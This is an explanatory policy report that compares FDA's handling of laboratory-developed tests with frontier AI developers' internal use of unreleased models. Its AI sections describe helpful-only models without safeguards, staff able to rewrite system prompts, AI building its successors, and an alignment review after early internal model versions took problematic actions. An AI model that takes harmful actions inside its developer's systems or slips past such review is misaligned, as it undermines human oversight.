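# FDA Oversight of Laboratory-Developed Tests as a Precedent for Governing AI Used Only by Its Developer

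## Tests and AI systems used by the institutions that build them

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. Some LDTs detect rare genetic diseases or common infections, and many now guide cancer treatment. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviewed diagnostic tests that manufacturers sold to other laboratories. It maintained that the same law covered LDTs but chose not to enforce it for most of them, a practice called enforcement discretion. In 2024 FDA issued a rule to end this practice. A federal court in Texas cancelled the rule in March 2025 on the ground that LDTs are not devices, and FDA did not appeal (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*, 2025).

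Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use new models for their own coding and research before anyone outside can try them, and they may never release some models. Lawmakers considering how to oversee such systems face a question that FDA faced with LDTs: what should a regulator do about a powerful tool that its maker uses but never sells?

### One blood sample, two routes

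Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a cancer patient carries a mutation that would make one drug a better choice than another. The doctor draws blood and sends it to a laboratory.

Suppose the laboratory uses a test kit, a diagnostic test that a manufacturer packages and sells for others to use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the kit is a device, a category of medical products that includes anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease". The kit had to go through premarket review, in which a regulator examines a product before anyone may sell or use it.

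That review is more demanding for tests whose errors could do more harm. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?* (2019) describes three tiers. Class I covers low-risk tests, such as cholesterol tests, most of which need no premarket review. Class II includes pregnancy tests, and most tests in this class do need review. Class III covers tests whose errors could do the most damage, such as a genetic test for choosing a cancer therapy. The manufacturer of a Class III kit normally has to submit studies showing that the test is safe and effective. The manufacturer of a less risky kit can often take an easier path, called 510(k) after a section of the Act, by showing that the kit is "substantially equivalent" to something already on the market. Once the kit passes review, the laboratory buys it, tests the patient's blood and sends the doctor a result.

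The same tube could instead go to a laboratory that built its own test. Its scientists chose the method, bought the instruments and chemicals, perhaps wrote software to interpret the signal, and tried the test on samples. When they were satisfied, they began running it on patients. Nobody at FDA saw their data. The laboratory did not have to tell FDA that the test existed, and it has no duty to report to FDA if the test goes wrong. The doctor still uses the result to choose a drug. The result may look just like the first laboratory's, and the doctor may well not know whether FDA ever cleared the test.

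Until March 2025, the second route was open because FDA chose not to close it. Since the Texas ruling that month, FDA has lacked the authority to close it for most, and possibly all, LDTs.

Laboratory-developed tests are not registered, so nobody can count them. The FDA has estimated that 650 laboratories develop them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, has said that most of the 11,633 laboratories permitted to develop them do so. The trade group's figure is at least about nine times the FDA's, and both count laboratories rather than tests.

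The second laboratory does have a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests* explains that FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of a diagnostic test and the quality of its design and manufacture, while the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates the quality of clinical laboratories and of the testing process under a 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). Both laboratories in the example need a CLIA certificate, but FDA has also scrutinized the kit itself.

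The second result may be just as good. Pew notes that some LDTs perform as well as reviewed kits or better, particularly in sophisticated laboratories with well-trained staff. The doctor can tell from the exemption who checked the test but not how carefully, and a good laboratory may have checked it very carefully.

### Measuring well and predicting badly

Whether a test works depends on both its analytical validity and its clinical validity. Analytical validity is how accurately the test measures the substance it is meant to measure. Clinical validity is how accurately the result identifies or predicts the patient's condition. A test can measure a substance very accurately and still fail to identify or predict the condition.

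A laboratory test can measure a protein perfectly and still mislead people about whether they have a disease. Ovarian tumors, for example, can raise the level of a protein called CA 125 in the blood, but Scientific American's *Why the FDA Wants More Control over Some Lab Tests* explains that many women with high levels do not have ovarian cancer, and many women with the cancer do not have high levels.

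In a hypothetical example, a laboratory offers 10,000 women a test that measures a protein like this one without error. Twenty of the women have ovarian cancer, and the protein is high in 16 of them. It is also high, for harmless reasons, in about 3% of the healthy women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein high | 16 | 300 | 316 |
| Protein normal | 4 | 9,680 | 9,684 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

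Of the 316 women with a positive result, 16 have cancer. That share, about 5%, is the test's positive predictive value. The other 300 positive results are false alarms, even though each is an accurate measurement.

The figure also depends heavily on who takes the test. If 10,000 women take it and 2,000 of them have cancer, the same rates produce 1,600 true positives and about 240 false positives, for a predictive value of 87%. So a laboratory can't claim that a test works without saying for whom, and checking the claim requires studies of patients as well as careful laboratory work.

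In June 2008 LabCorp, a large commercial laboratory company, began offering OvaSure, a blood test for early ovarian cancer in high-risk women. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, later evaluations found that the researcher who developed the test had miscalculated its predictive value, and that only 1 in 15 positive results was correct. A woman with a false positive might have had her ovaries removed unnecessarily.

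OvaSure also shows that the "single laboratory" requirement in the definition of an LDT has legal consequences. LabCorp marketed the test as an LDT, but FDA replied in a warning letter that LabCorp had neither developed the test nor made its components, and that the test therefore fell outside the exemption. LabCorp withdrew it the following month.

FDA's premarket review covers both kinds of validity. CLIA inspections deal with the analytical kind and leave clinical validity to the laboratory.

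### AI that stays with its developer

Internal use is a company's use of an AI system it developed, whether or not it ever releases the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses the term "internal deployment" and defines it more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The broader definition is more useful here because a company can sell a model to the public while its own staff work with a less restricted version.

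The primer identifies three features of in-house systems. The first is that the system itself may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than anything customers get. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, but their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An in-house system might be able to read the company's confidential code, write the software that trains its successor, and run that software on the company's computers.

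Privileged access covers who can use the system and how deeply they can alter it. Those with access could be the whole company, a few teams, a handful of executives or other AI systems. Stix and colleagues worry about the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. An employee who could rewrite it might instruct the model to act in that employee's own interest.

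Privileged application refers to the work an AI system does for its developer. This ranges from helping staff with everyday tasks, to doing part of a project and having a person act on the output, to working as a virtual employee that makes its own decisions. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about the use of AI systems for AI research, because a system can help build a more capable successor, which can then take over the work and help build the next one.

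Stix and colleagues openly acknowledge that much of this was informed guesswork when the primer came out in April 2025. They had no public evidence of what permissions companies gave their in-house systems. Nine months later, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) kept the same three dimensions and added some testimony from the companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and had described its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". These are an executive's claims about his own company, but they make it hard to dismiss the third feature as hypothetical.

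The claim that internal models are more capable than public ones is separate from the three features. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* says only that in-house systems "may possess capabilities significantly ahead of the public frontier", especially in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Internal use of an old model with its safeguards off would still raise questions, though a new model that nobody outside the developer has seen raises more.

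A developer can have a model in-house long before releasing it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives February 24, 2026 as the date an early version became available for internal use. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on April 7. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues use the same model as their example of the weeks or months that frontier models first spend in-house.

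Just before February 24, Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour internal review of its alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The company had never done this before opening a model to its staff, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and widespread use began. The card also describes problematic actions by early internal versions and problems that Anthropic found in its own safety processes after using the model. In April, Anthropic offered the model to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity, but not to the general public.

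The procedure is similar to the one a laboratory follows on the second route. The builder tests what it has made, decides that it is good enough and starts using it. A day is a short time for such a decision, but Anthropic deserves credit for holding a review and publishing an account of it.

Regulators tend to impose requirements at the point of sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes much of FDA's power over drug companies to the requirement that a company satisfy the agency before marketing a drug. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited the same approach, assuming that deployment follows development and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market. An LDT never enters the market as a product, since the laboratory sells only results. An in-house AI system may involve no sale at all. Some recent AI laws, including California's,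 mention internal use, but their reach varies.

LDTs and internal AI systems also differ in how soon they can affect people outside the institution. An LDT stays in the laboratory, but its result goes to a patient and can hurt them within days. An AI system that writes training code may affect nobody outside the company for months, and then affect everyone who uses the next model.

### Two meanings of "precedent"

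The LDT litigation offers very little binding legal precedent for AI. A federal district court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one depended on the meaning of "device" in a statute about medical products. Its closest connection to AI is medical software, and the Congressional Research Service lists the ruling's implications for such software as an open question.

In policy debates, and here, "precedent" is used more loosely to mean an earlier experience that lawmakers can learn from, whether as a model or a warning. *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the word in the same way. It reports a search across US federal agencies for case studies relevant to advanced AI, and the results include the Environmental Protection Agency, several financial regulators and the office that oversees commercial spaceflight.

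Nobody appears to have published a comparison between LDTs and frontier developers' internal use of AI, so critics have not yet examined the one made here. Stix and colleagues included medical devices in their survey of other dangerous industries, but focused mostly on biological agents, chemicals and pesticides.

The closest work concerns AI inside hospitals. In *Lessons for Local Oversight of AI in Medicine* (2024; summarized by the health-policy institute Penn LDI), Daniel Herman, Jenna Reece and Gary Weissman propose CLIA-style oversight for medical AI, with an accountable person on site and constant checks that the system still works on local patients. Weissman adds that many academic medical centers are building their own AI and that most consider it exempt from FDA oversight. Their position is much like that of laboratories that develop their own tests.

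Pathologists have explicitly linked in-house AI to LDTs, and they favor the exemption. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), by Calderaro and colleagues, argues that hospital laboratories should build their own AI tools within the framework that already governs LDTs. It says that many useful tools will never interest a company that has to pay for FDA authorization, and that the 2024 rule threatened to "regulate them out of existence". This is a serious argument for leaving in-house tools alone, but it relies on a pathologist who validates the tool locally and answers for its use. A frontier developer does not automatically have anyone in that role.

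## Enforcement discretion and the growth of the exemption, 1976 to 2023

Laboratory-developed tests were exempt from FDA oversight in practice for almost fifty years because FDA mostly left them alone, though Congress never wrote an exemption for them. For much of that time, nobody had to settle why they were exempt.

### Three ways to be left alone

FDA's explanation was enforcement discretion, which the Congressional Research Service describes as "choosing not to enforce applicable legal requirements". On this view, the requirements still apply, so a laboratory that skips a required premarket review is breaking the law even if FDA does nothing. FDA's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a brief defending the 2024 rule, repeated the agency's warning that its leniency did not "alter the fact that it is illegal" to offer a noncompliant test.

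In a statutory exemption, Congress itself lifts a duty, usually on conditions. Pharmacists who mix a drug for a particular patient, a practice called compounding, need no new-drug approval if they meet conditions that Congress added to the Act in 1997. When FDA (2014) refused a Washington Legal Foundation petition to stop claiming authority over LDTs, it noted that the Act has no such provision for them. Device law does exempt licensed practitioners from some duties when they make a device solely for their own practice. But when FDA proposed to end its LDT policy in the Federal Register (2023), it read that exemption as covering individual practitioners, not the hospitals or companies that employ them.

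An agency can exercise enforcement discretion only over products within its jurisdiction. A product outside the statute is subject to no duty that the agency could waive.

| | Does device law cover the test? | Is a laboratory that skips review breaking the law? | Who can end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement discretion | Yes | Yes, if the law requires review | The agency |
| Statutory exemption | Yes, but Congress has lifted some duties | No, if it meets the conditions | Congress |
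| No jurisdiction | No | No | Congress |

A laboratory director in 1985 could not have told whether FDA was using enforcement discretion, was bound by a statutory exemption, or lacked jurisdiction, because in each case FDA required nothing of the laboratory. If FDA later decided to regulate, it could end its enforcement discretion on its own, but in the other two cases it would have to go to Congress.

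FDA regarded the policy as its own, so it also decided which tests the policy covered. According to the 2024 brief, enforcement discretion never applied to certain tests for screening donated blood, tests for declared emergencies, or tests that consumers buy without meaningful involvement by a health professional.

### Silence, then "home brew"

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created the modern system of risk classes and premarket review. Congress also added "in vitro reagent", a substance for testing samples outside the body, to the legal definition of a device, but did not mention tests that laboratories make for themselves.

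FDA did not announce that it would leave those tests alone. It wrote in the Federal Register that enforcement discretion "developed as a matter of general practice". FDA later gave sensible reasons for the practice, mainly that the tests of the 1970s were simple and local. But of the explanations of the policy that its lawyers cited as examples in 2024, the earliest dates from 1996. It is hard to tell whether officials in 1976 considered in-house tests and chose restraint, or did not think about them.

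The American Clinical Laboratory Association's *ACLA LDT Complaint* (2024), which opened the lawsuit against the rule, argues that FDA claimed no authority over laboratories' testing for sixteen years, until it circulated a draft guide in August 1992. The guide was mostly about test kits that companies were selling without approval, but FDA briefly remarked in it that laboratories were making "home brew" products, and that these were "subject to the same regulatory requirements as any unapproved medical device".

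Within three months a law firm representing laboratories had petitioned FDA to drop the idea. FDA never finalized the guide, and in 1993 it announced it did "not intend to routinely exercise its authority over home-brew tests". Laboratories could take this as reassurance, but by saying "routinely" FDA kept its claim to authority over the tests.

FDA next regulated what it called the "primary ingredients" of most LDTs. A 1997 rule restricted the sale, distribution and use of analyte-specific reagents, the chemicals or antibodies that identify a particular substance in a sample. In the preamble, which explains the rule, FDA stated that laboratories developing their own tests were "acting as manufacturers of medical devices". But it also credited these tests with raising standards of care in many circumstances, warned that major regulatory changes could harm public health, and concluded that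 regulating all in-house tests was not appropriate "at this time".

In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review of the case, Papagiannopoulos reports FDA's lawyers' argument that the agency had claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests continuously since 1977. That year, FDA's first rule under the new device law told manufacturers to register but exempted clinical laboratories that mainly provide a service using "a previously manufactured device". The lawyers argue that laboratories would not have needed this exemption if they could never be manufacturers. They also cite a 1973 rule that defined diagnostic products to include "systems", with no exception for systems that laboratories make. The American Clinical Laboratory Association replies that the 1973 rule required labels on the "retail package", so FDA must have had finished products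 in mind.

The argument from 1977 is a fair inference. A careful reader of that rule could have worked out that some laboratories might count as device makers, but the rule did not plainly state that a test built and used on the premises was subject to device law. FDA made that statement in 1992. Its 2023 list of occasions on which it had recognized LDTs as devices starts even later, in 1997.

### The sample travels instead of the test

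According to FDA, a typical LDT in 1976 was a manual procedure that specialized staff ran in small numbers for local patients, often to diagnose a rare disease. Its components were legally marketed for clinical use. The pathologist who interpreted the result and the doctor who acted on it worked in the same institution, and both took part in the patient's care.

By 2014, FDA described a growing number of corporations that each offered a few complex, high-risk tests nationwide. The 2023 proposal describes automated instruments and software, and laboratories that process very large volumes of samples from across the country. Some companies sold genetic screening of fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood. Other tests used an algorithm to turn measurements into a score, with little explanation of how. Laboratories also increasingly used components that were not legal to market for clinical use,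 such as those labeled for research only.

None of this necessarily took a test outside FDA's definition of an LDT. FDA treated "a single laboratory" as a facility with a single CLIA certificate, and the definition put no limit on where the patients lived. A company could keep its test in one building, receive blood samples from all fifty states, and reach the same national market as a manufacturer that shipped test kits across the country. In-house tests were no longer reliably small-scale and local, although the wording of the definition had not changed.

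Other tests were presented as LDTs but did not fit the definition, because no single laboratory designed, made and used them. A company might, for example, design a test at one site and run it at three others. LabCorp's ovarian cancer test, OvaSure, was an early case. FDA also complained of businesses that claimed a connection to a laboratory in order to use the exemption. Its phrase "IVDs offered as LDTs" (IVD stands for in vitro diagnostic) covers all tests that certified laboratories make, use and present as LDTs, whether or not they fit the definition.

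FDA wrote in its 2023 proposal that the industry had come to treat enforcement discretion as an alternative pathway to market, and that companies "launched" tests as LDTs. In some cases, a laboratory had asked FDA to authorize a test, failed to meet the requirements, and offered it as an LDT anyway.

FDA could have acted against tests outside its definition without changing any policy, and it did send some warning letters. But it had excused laboratories from registering their tests, so it had no list to check. Its lawyers explained that device makers must register because "FDA cannot inspect what it does not know about".

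The same lack of data weakens FDA's account of how the sector grew. Zinberg (2023), in *Unwise and Unauthorized*, a policy brief from the Paragon Health Institute, objects that nobody knows precisely how often laboratories use LDTs, where, or for what clinical purposes. FDA's economists found estimates of annual US revenue from LDTs ranging from $2.4 billion to $97 billion. Zinberg also considers national reach useful, and notes that laboratories had tests for HIV, SARS and H1N1 influenza long before FDA-approved ones were available. These are good points, but they qualify FDA's account rather than overturn it, because Zinberg also describes a large industry, in which LDTs may account for as many as half of the 3.3 billion diagnostic tests performed in the US each year.

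Zinberg argues, less convincingly, that changed circumstances cannot have prompted the 2023 proposal because FDA had claimed authority since 1992. An agency can hold a power for decades and find a reason to use it only when the risks grow.

### FDA tries to take the exemption back

FDA began in 2006 by drafting guidance for one kind of LDT, a test that runs patient data through an algorithm to produce a result that another laboratory could not independently derive and a doctor could not interpret without the developer's help. It revised the draft in 2007 and never finalized it. In June 2010 it announced that it would reconsider enforcement discretion for all LDTs.

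Congress responded in 2012 with a five-year requirement that FDA give the relevant committees 60 days' notice before issuing any guidance on LDTs. The law left open whether FDA had authority over the tests. Laboratories could cite it as a restraint on FDA, while FDA observed that Congress had known of the agency's plans and had not limited the agency's authority.

On July 31, 2014, FDA rejected three petitions about LDTs, the oldest filed almost eight years earlier, and notified Congress that it would issue draft guidance. It published the drafts in October, sorting LDTs into three groups by risk. The first group would stay entirely exempt from regulation. For the second, laboratories would have to register with FDA, or at least notify it of their tests, and report harmful events. For the third, they would also have to meet quality requirements and, where it applied, go through premarket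 review. FDA planned to phase in these requirements over nine years.

FDA spent two years working through more than 300 sets of comments, which ranged from strong support to strong opposition. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee directed the agency to "suspend further efforts to finalize" the guidance and to work with Congress on legislation instead. The instruction lacked the force of a statute, but the committee helps set FDA's budget. That November, FDA announced that it would not finalize the guidance.

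A nonbinding discussion paper followed in January 2017 and proposed much lighter oversight. FDA would focus on new and significantly modified tests of high or moderate risk. Tests already on the market would be "grandfathered", meaning that FDA would not expect them to meet most or all of its requirements unless public health demanded it. FDA continued to assert its authority over LDTs, and in a 2019 warning letter it told a company that the agency had never created a legal "carve-out" for them.

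### The general counsel's doubts

In June 2020, Robert Charrow, general counsel of FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sent FDA's commissioner a memorandum questioning whether the agency had authority over LDTs at all.

As the American Clinical Laboratory Association quotes the memorandum, Charrow found no mention of LDTs in the 1976 law, the House report on it, or the floor debates. He dated FDA's first claim of authority over them to 1992. He thought LDTs were more like "a doctor's development and use of a medical procedure" than like goods, and that the department's own rules under Medicare and CLIA "strongly suggest" that LDTs are not devices.

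Charrow also argued that laboratories belonging to state health departments or state universities might escape premarket review, even if their tests were devices, because a state is not a "person" under the Act. Zinberg explains that the Act's premarket duties fall on a "person", which it defines to include individuals, partnerships, corporations and associations. The Act defines "State" separately. According to BioWorld's news report *HHS general counsel*, Charrow also doubted whether FDA could regulate a test that a laboratory does not usually offer for sale across state lines. The old law was an awkward fit for laboratories that receive samples from other states but perform the test in-house.

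On August 19, 2020, with COVID-19 tests in heavy demand, HHS announced that FDA would not require premarket review of LDTs unless it first went through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Prohibits FDA from Requiring Premarket Review of LDTs* (2020) noted that HHS had put the one-paragraph announcement on a coronavirus page of its website, without a press release or a notice in the Federal Register.

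The HHS announcement told FDA which procedure to use to require premarket review of LDTs. In GenomeWeb's *Stakeholders Scramble to Predict Impact of HHS Move*, the lawyer Gail Javitt pointed out that HHS "never said FDA didn't have jurisdiction over LDTs", though Charrow's memorandum, which informed the announcement, raised doubts about that jurisdiction. ASCP's *HHS Reverses Course on LDTs, Bars FDA from Requiring Premarket Review* (2020), from a society of pathologists and laboratory professionals, reported the announcement more broadly, as a declaration that FDA lacked the authority to require such review. It contrasted the new policy with the view of Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, that FDA's oversight of LDTs was "long settled".

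In November 2021, under a new administration and with new legal advice, HHS withdrew the announcement. This restored FDA's earlier policy, but the agency's opponents could still quote a written opinion from the department's former top lawyer in court.

### Two bills with opposite answers

Congress could at any point have ended the argument over whether an LDT was a device. The VALID Act, which members introduced in both chambers in March 2020, would have made the question irrelevant by putting both kits and LDTs in a new legal category, the "in vitro clinical test", separate from drugs and devices. It would also have given FDA explicit authority to review these tests before use.

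The rival VITAL Act, also from 2020, would have placed LDTs under CLIA alone and barred FDA from regulating them as devices. It would have made the laboratories' interpretation of existing law explicit.

Neither bill passed. VALID's supporters reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. They also had a promising chance to pass it in 2022 as part of a law Congress had to enact, which renewed the user fees companies pay to help fund FDA's reviews, but Congress left it out. One likely reason for the stalemate is that laboratories already had in practice most of what VITAL offered them, so they did not need Congress to act. Those who wanted FDA review, including many kit manufacturers, had to get a contested bill through both chambers.

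Both sides then used the bill's failure as evidence. Laboratories argued that Congress would hardly have considered giving FDA this authority if FDA already had it. FDA could answer that Congress had repeatedly considered the issue and never taken the authority away. The failure proves neither point, since members can vote against clarifying a law for many reasons.

### What each side had come to depend on

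By 2023, laboratories had built a large part of modern diagnostics on the assumption that FDA would not actively regulate their tests. Every FDA retreat, from the 1993 assurance to the 2017 paper, made that assumption more reasonable. Doctors also came to depend on the tests, especially where no approved kit existed. By offering to grandfather existing tests, FDA in effect admitted that it could not treat them as new.

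Kit manufacturers paid for studies and waited for FDA's decision on the understanding that all test makers had to, and then competed with laboratories that had done neither. FDA reported manufacturers' concern that once a company had won authorization for a new test, laboratories would develop similar tests without meeting the same requirements. In 2021 AdvaMed, a trade association for medical technology companies, called for FDA to hold all developers of diagnostic tests to the same standards.

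Some laboratories had hedged on whether LDTs were devices by seeking FDA authorization for their own. Between 2017 and 2023, FDA reviewed more than 40 ordinary marketing submissions for tests that their makers called LDTs and authorized roughly half of them, using powers that apply only to devices. Both sides also cited federal payment rules. The laboratories noted that Medicare paid for LDTs as services. FDA pointed to a Medicare provision that sets special payment terms for certain tests offered only by their original laboratory, on condition that FDA has cleared or approved them.

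When FDA published its proposed rule in October 2023, it accepted that some tests would leave the market. It preliminarily concluded that the benefits to public health outweighed any reliance on the old policy. The proposal drew more than 6,000 comments.

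## How well tests without outside review performed

Many comments on FDA's proposal were about whether LDTs were failing patients. FDA had collected examples of tests that misled doctors, while pathologists had studies in which laboratories got almost every answer right. The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because nobody has examined a random sample of LDTs.

### Twenty problem tests

In November 2015 FDA published *The Public Health Evidence for FDA Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests*, a report on 20 LDTs that had harmed patients or might have. It came out just before a House committee hearing on LDTs, and members had asked for evidence of harm at the previous hearing (Sachs 2015, *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*). FDA collected these cases to show that failures happened, so they cannot be used to estimate how common failures were. Some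 representatives still criticized FDA for producing only 20 cases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole*.

The list included three tests that, in FDA's view, lacked evidence of clinical validity. One was OvaSure, the ovarian cancer test that LabCorp withdrew in 2008. Another was a fibromyalgia test whose marker, according to FDA, had no demonstrated link to the disease. The third was a genetic test for heart disease risk that FDA considered inadequately validated.

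A month later, the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, published a case-by-case reply, *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015). The society agreed that OvaSure "lacks validity". It argued that a modernized CLIA program could have assessed the fibromyalgia and heart disease tests, but did not defend the tests themselves. In its view, FDA oversight might have prevented harm in only a few of the 20 cases.

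Some of the society's objections are strong. OvaCheck, another ovarian cancer test on the list, never went on sale in the United States, because other scientists reanalyzed the published data and found serious flaws. FDA also listed a whooping cough test whose false positives led doctors to declare an outbreak that had not occurred. The society replied that the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, had reviewed the test's validation and found it sound. It also said that the doctors had misread the results.

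The society's defense of Lyme disease tests is much weaker. FDA had described eight false positives from a laboratory that ran 50,000 to 70,000 tests. The society divided eight by 50,000 and concluded that only 0.016% of results were false positives. But those eight were the errors that somebody had noticed and reported, and nobody had rechecked the other results. The society also contradicted its own figure in the same passage, writing that Lyme tests have high false positive rates, whether or not FDA has cleared them, because developers design them to miss as few infections as possible.

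A dispute over prenatal screening also involved error rates with different denominators. The Association for Molecular Pathology cited a false positive rate of 0.08% for tests of fetal DNA in the mother's blood. In its 2023 Federal Register proposal, FDA cited a New York Times investigation that found positive results to be wrong about 85% of the time. Both figures could be true of the same test if the condition is rare enough. If 14 of 100,000 fetuses have the condition, a test that finds all 14 and wrongly flags 0.08% of the rest produces about 80 false positives, so about 85% of its positive results are wrong. FDA later agreed with critics that such tests are for screening and that doctors should not use them to confirm an abnormality, but it argued that proper labeling would make the limits clearer.

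The society's best general point is that outside review doesn't stop doctors from misusing a test. Its example is the FDA-approved PSA test for prostate cancer, which probably led to many unnecessary biopsies and to diagnoses of cancers that would never have killed the patient. So a list of harmful LDTs is weak evidence about the value of review unless it is compared with a similar list of reviewed tests.

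FDA kept collecting cases, including one in which a patient received an implanted defibrillator after a genetic test wrongly indicated a heart disorder, and the device then delivered inappropriate shocks. A memorandum supporting the 2024 rule described dozens of concerns about LDTs. FDA dated 4 of them to 2008–2011, 10 to 2012–2015, 15 to 2016–2019 and 23 to 2020–2023. The agency took the increase as a sign of a growing problem. It may have been right, but more tests on the market or closer attention from FDA would have produced the same pattern.

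### How regulators caught Theranos

The most notorious LDT failure, at the Silicon Valley company Theranos, was becoming public just as FDA published its list. Theranos offered blood tests that needed only a few drops from a fingertip, and ran some of them as LDTs on a machine it had designed. In 2015 a former laboratory employee complained to CMS, the agency that administers CLIA. CMS inspected the company's laboratory in Newark, California, that autumn, and warned in January 2016 that problems there put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos voided two years of results from its machine, and in July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate.

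FDA inspectors also visited Theranos in 2015 and objected that it was using its tiny blood-collection tube without the clearance the tube needed as a device. But CMS shut the laboratory down, which is evidence that regulators can enforce CLIA. However, CMS acted on an insider's complaint, after patients had been receiving results for about two years. FDA's premarket review would have required evidence of accuracy before the first patient's test.

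### COVID-19 tests, with review and without

Early in 2020, premarket review kept laboratories from using their own COVID-19 tests. FDA's enforcement discretion did not cover tests for declared emergencies, so a laboratory generally needed an emergency use authorization before offering one. To authorize a test, FDA had to find it reasonable to believe that the test "may be effective", a lower standard than the reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness that ordinary review requires.

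The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) examined January to May 2020 using FDA's records, interviews, and survey responses from 237 test developers. FDA had expected a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to meet the country's early needs. For weeks, many laboratories could not use that test, FDA had authorized no other, and its rules kept out possible substitutes. FDA was slow to realize how little testing was being done, partly because it had limited contact with the public health laboratories that were using CDC's test.

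According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page, FDA issued a new testing policy on February 29 that took effect immediately. Laboratories could now begin testing patients with a test they had validated themselves while seeking authorization.

FDA denies that its policies caused unnecessary delay. It offered developers a template for their requests in January, had discussed requests with 100 manufacturers by the end of February, and authorized some tests within a day of receiving complete data. That day doesn't include the time developers needed to assemble the data, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that they struggled to get patient samples. FDA's defense is strongest on test quality, because many of the delayed tests it later examined were not ready.

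FDA found design or validation problems in 82 (66%) of the first 125 emergency requests from laboratories for molecular COVID-19 tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, according to its 2023 proposal in the Federal Register. In one case the proposal describes, a laboratory had validated its test so poorly that a proper validation changed the measured performance 400-fold, and the laboratory withdrew the test from the market. Some laboratories that were already testing patients sent FDA no validation data.

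An academic medical center had tried its test on only 12 positive samples, and the test had detected all of them. FDA asked for 12 more. The test detected 71% of all 24 samples, so it detected only about five of the second 12. A test that detects 71% of infections has less than a 2% chance of detecting 12 in a row, so the first samples may well have been easier to detect than the second.

The 66% figure counts tests with design or validation problems, which may leave a good test without enough supporting evidence, so it does not show that two-thirds of the tests were inaccurate. One commenter from an academic medical center said its laboratory had deliberately submitted "minimal verification data" to get FDA's advice on next steps. Laboratories also faced chemical shortages and pressure to expand testing very quickly. FDA acknowledged finding similar problems in COVID-19 tests from test-kit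 manufacturers, so the figure is not evidence that laboratories did worse than manufacturers.

The number is still troubling because these tests used a well-understood technique. Many of the laboratories that FDA spoke to did not know what proper validation involved, and CLIA certification had not ensured that they knew. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that skipping or delaying review made tests available faster but let problematic ones reach the market.

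### Nineteen laboratories and one approved test

FDA's best evidence on accuracy came from SPOT/Dx, a pilot study of tests that sequence tumor DNA. The tests looked for mutations in two genes, KRAS and NRAS, that help doctors choose drugs for colorectal cancer. The organizers sent the same samples to 19 laboratories that used their own tests, then compared the results with those of an FDA-approved test for the same purpose. The samples included physical material made to resemble preserved tumor tissue ("wet" samples) and files of sequencing data with mutations added by computer ("dry" samples).

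FDA reports that seven of the 19 laboratories identified every variant correctly, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more. The approved test found every variant in both kinds of sample. Two laboratories could therefore have disagreed about whether the same patient was eligible for a drug.

Pathologists then reanalyzed the data using the methods of the College of American Pathologists' own testing program and described the laboratories' performance as "excellent". FDA correctly replied that even in the reanalysis only eight laboratories had a perfect score. FDA put less emphasis on the fall in the number of laboratories with many errors, from nine to four, though the original analysis counted laboratories with five or more errors and the reanalysis counted those with more than five. The scoring method strongly affected how bad the weaker laboratories looked.

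The comparison also included only one laboratory running the approved test, and it ran the test exactly as intended. In ordinary use, many laboratories would run it, with varying skill and sometimes with changes of their own. SPOT/Dx shows that the approved test can work very well and that several LDTs did not, but it can't show how large the difference would be in practice.

The other studies FDA cited were less useful for this comparison. One, by the group Friends of Cancer Research, found substantial variability among tests that measure how many mutations a tumor carries. A commenter pointed out that two FDA-authorized tests in the study also varied, and FDA conceded that the study did not show LDTs to be worse. FDA also stopped citing a paper on lung cancer tests after a commenter objected that a company with an interest in the outcome had funded it and that the LDT studied was European.

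### Tests that laboratories passed easily

The studies on the other side mostly used proficiency testing, in which an organizer sends prepared samples to many laboratories and checks their answers. Kim and colleagues (*JAMA Oncology*, 2018) used 6,897 responses from the College of American Pathologists' program to compare LDTs with FDA-approved tests for mutations in the genes BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, which doctors use to choose cancer treatments. Both groups of tests were more than 97% accurate overall.

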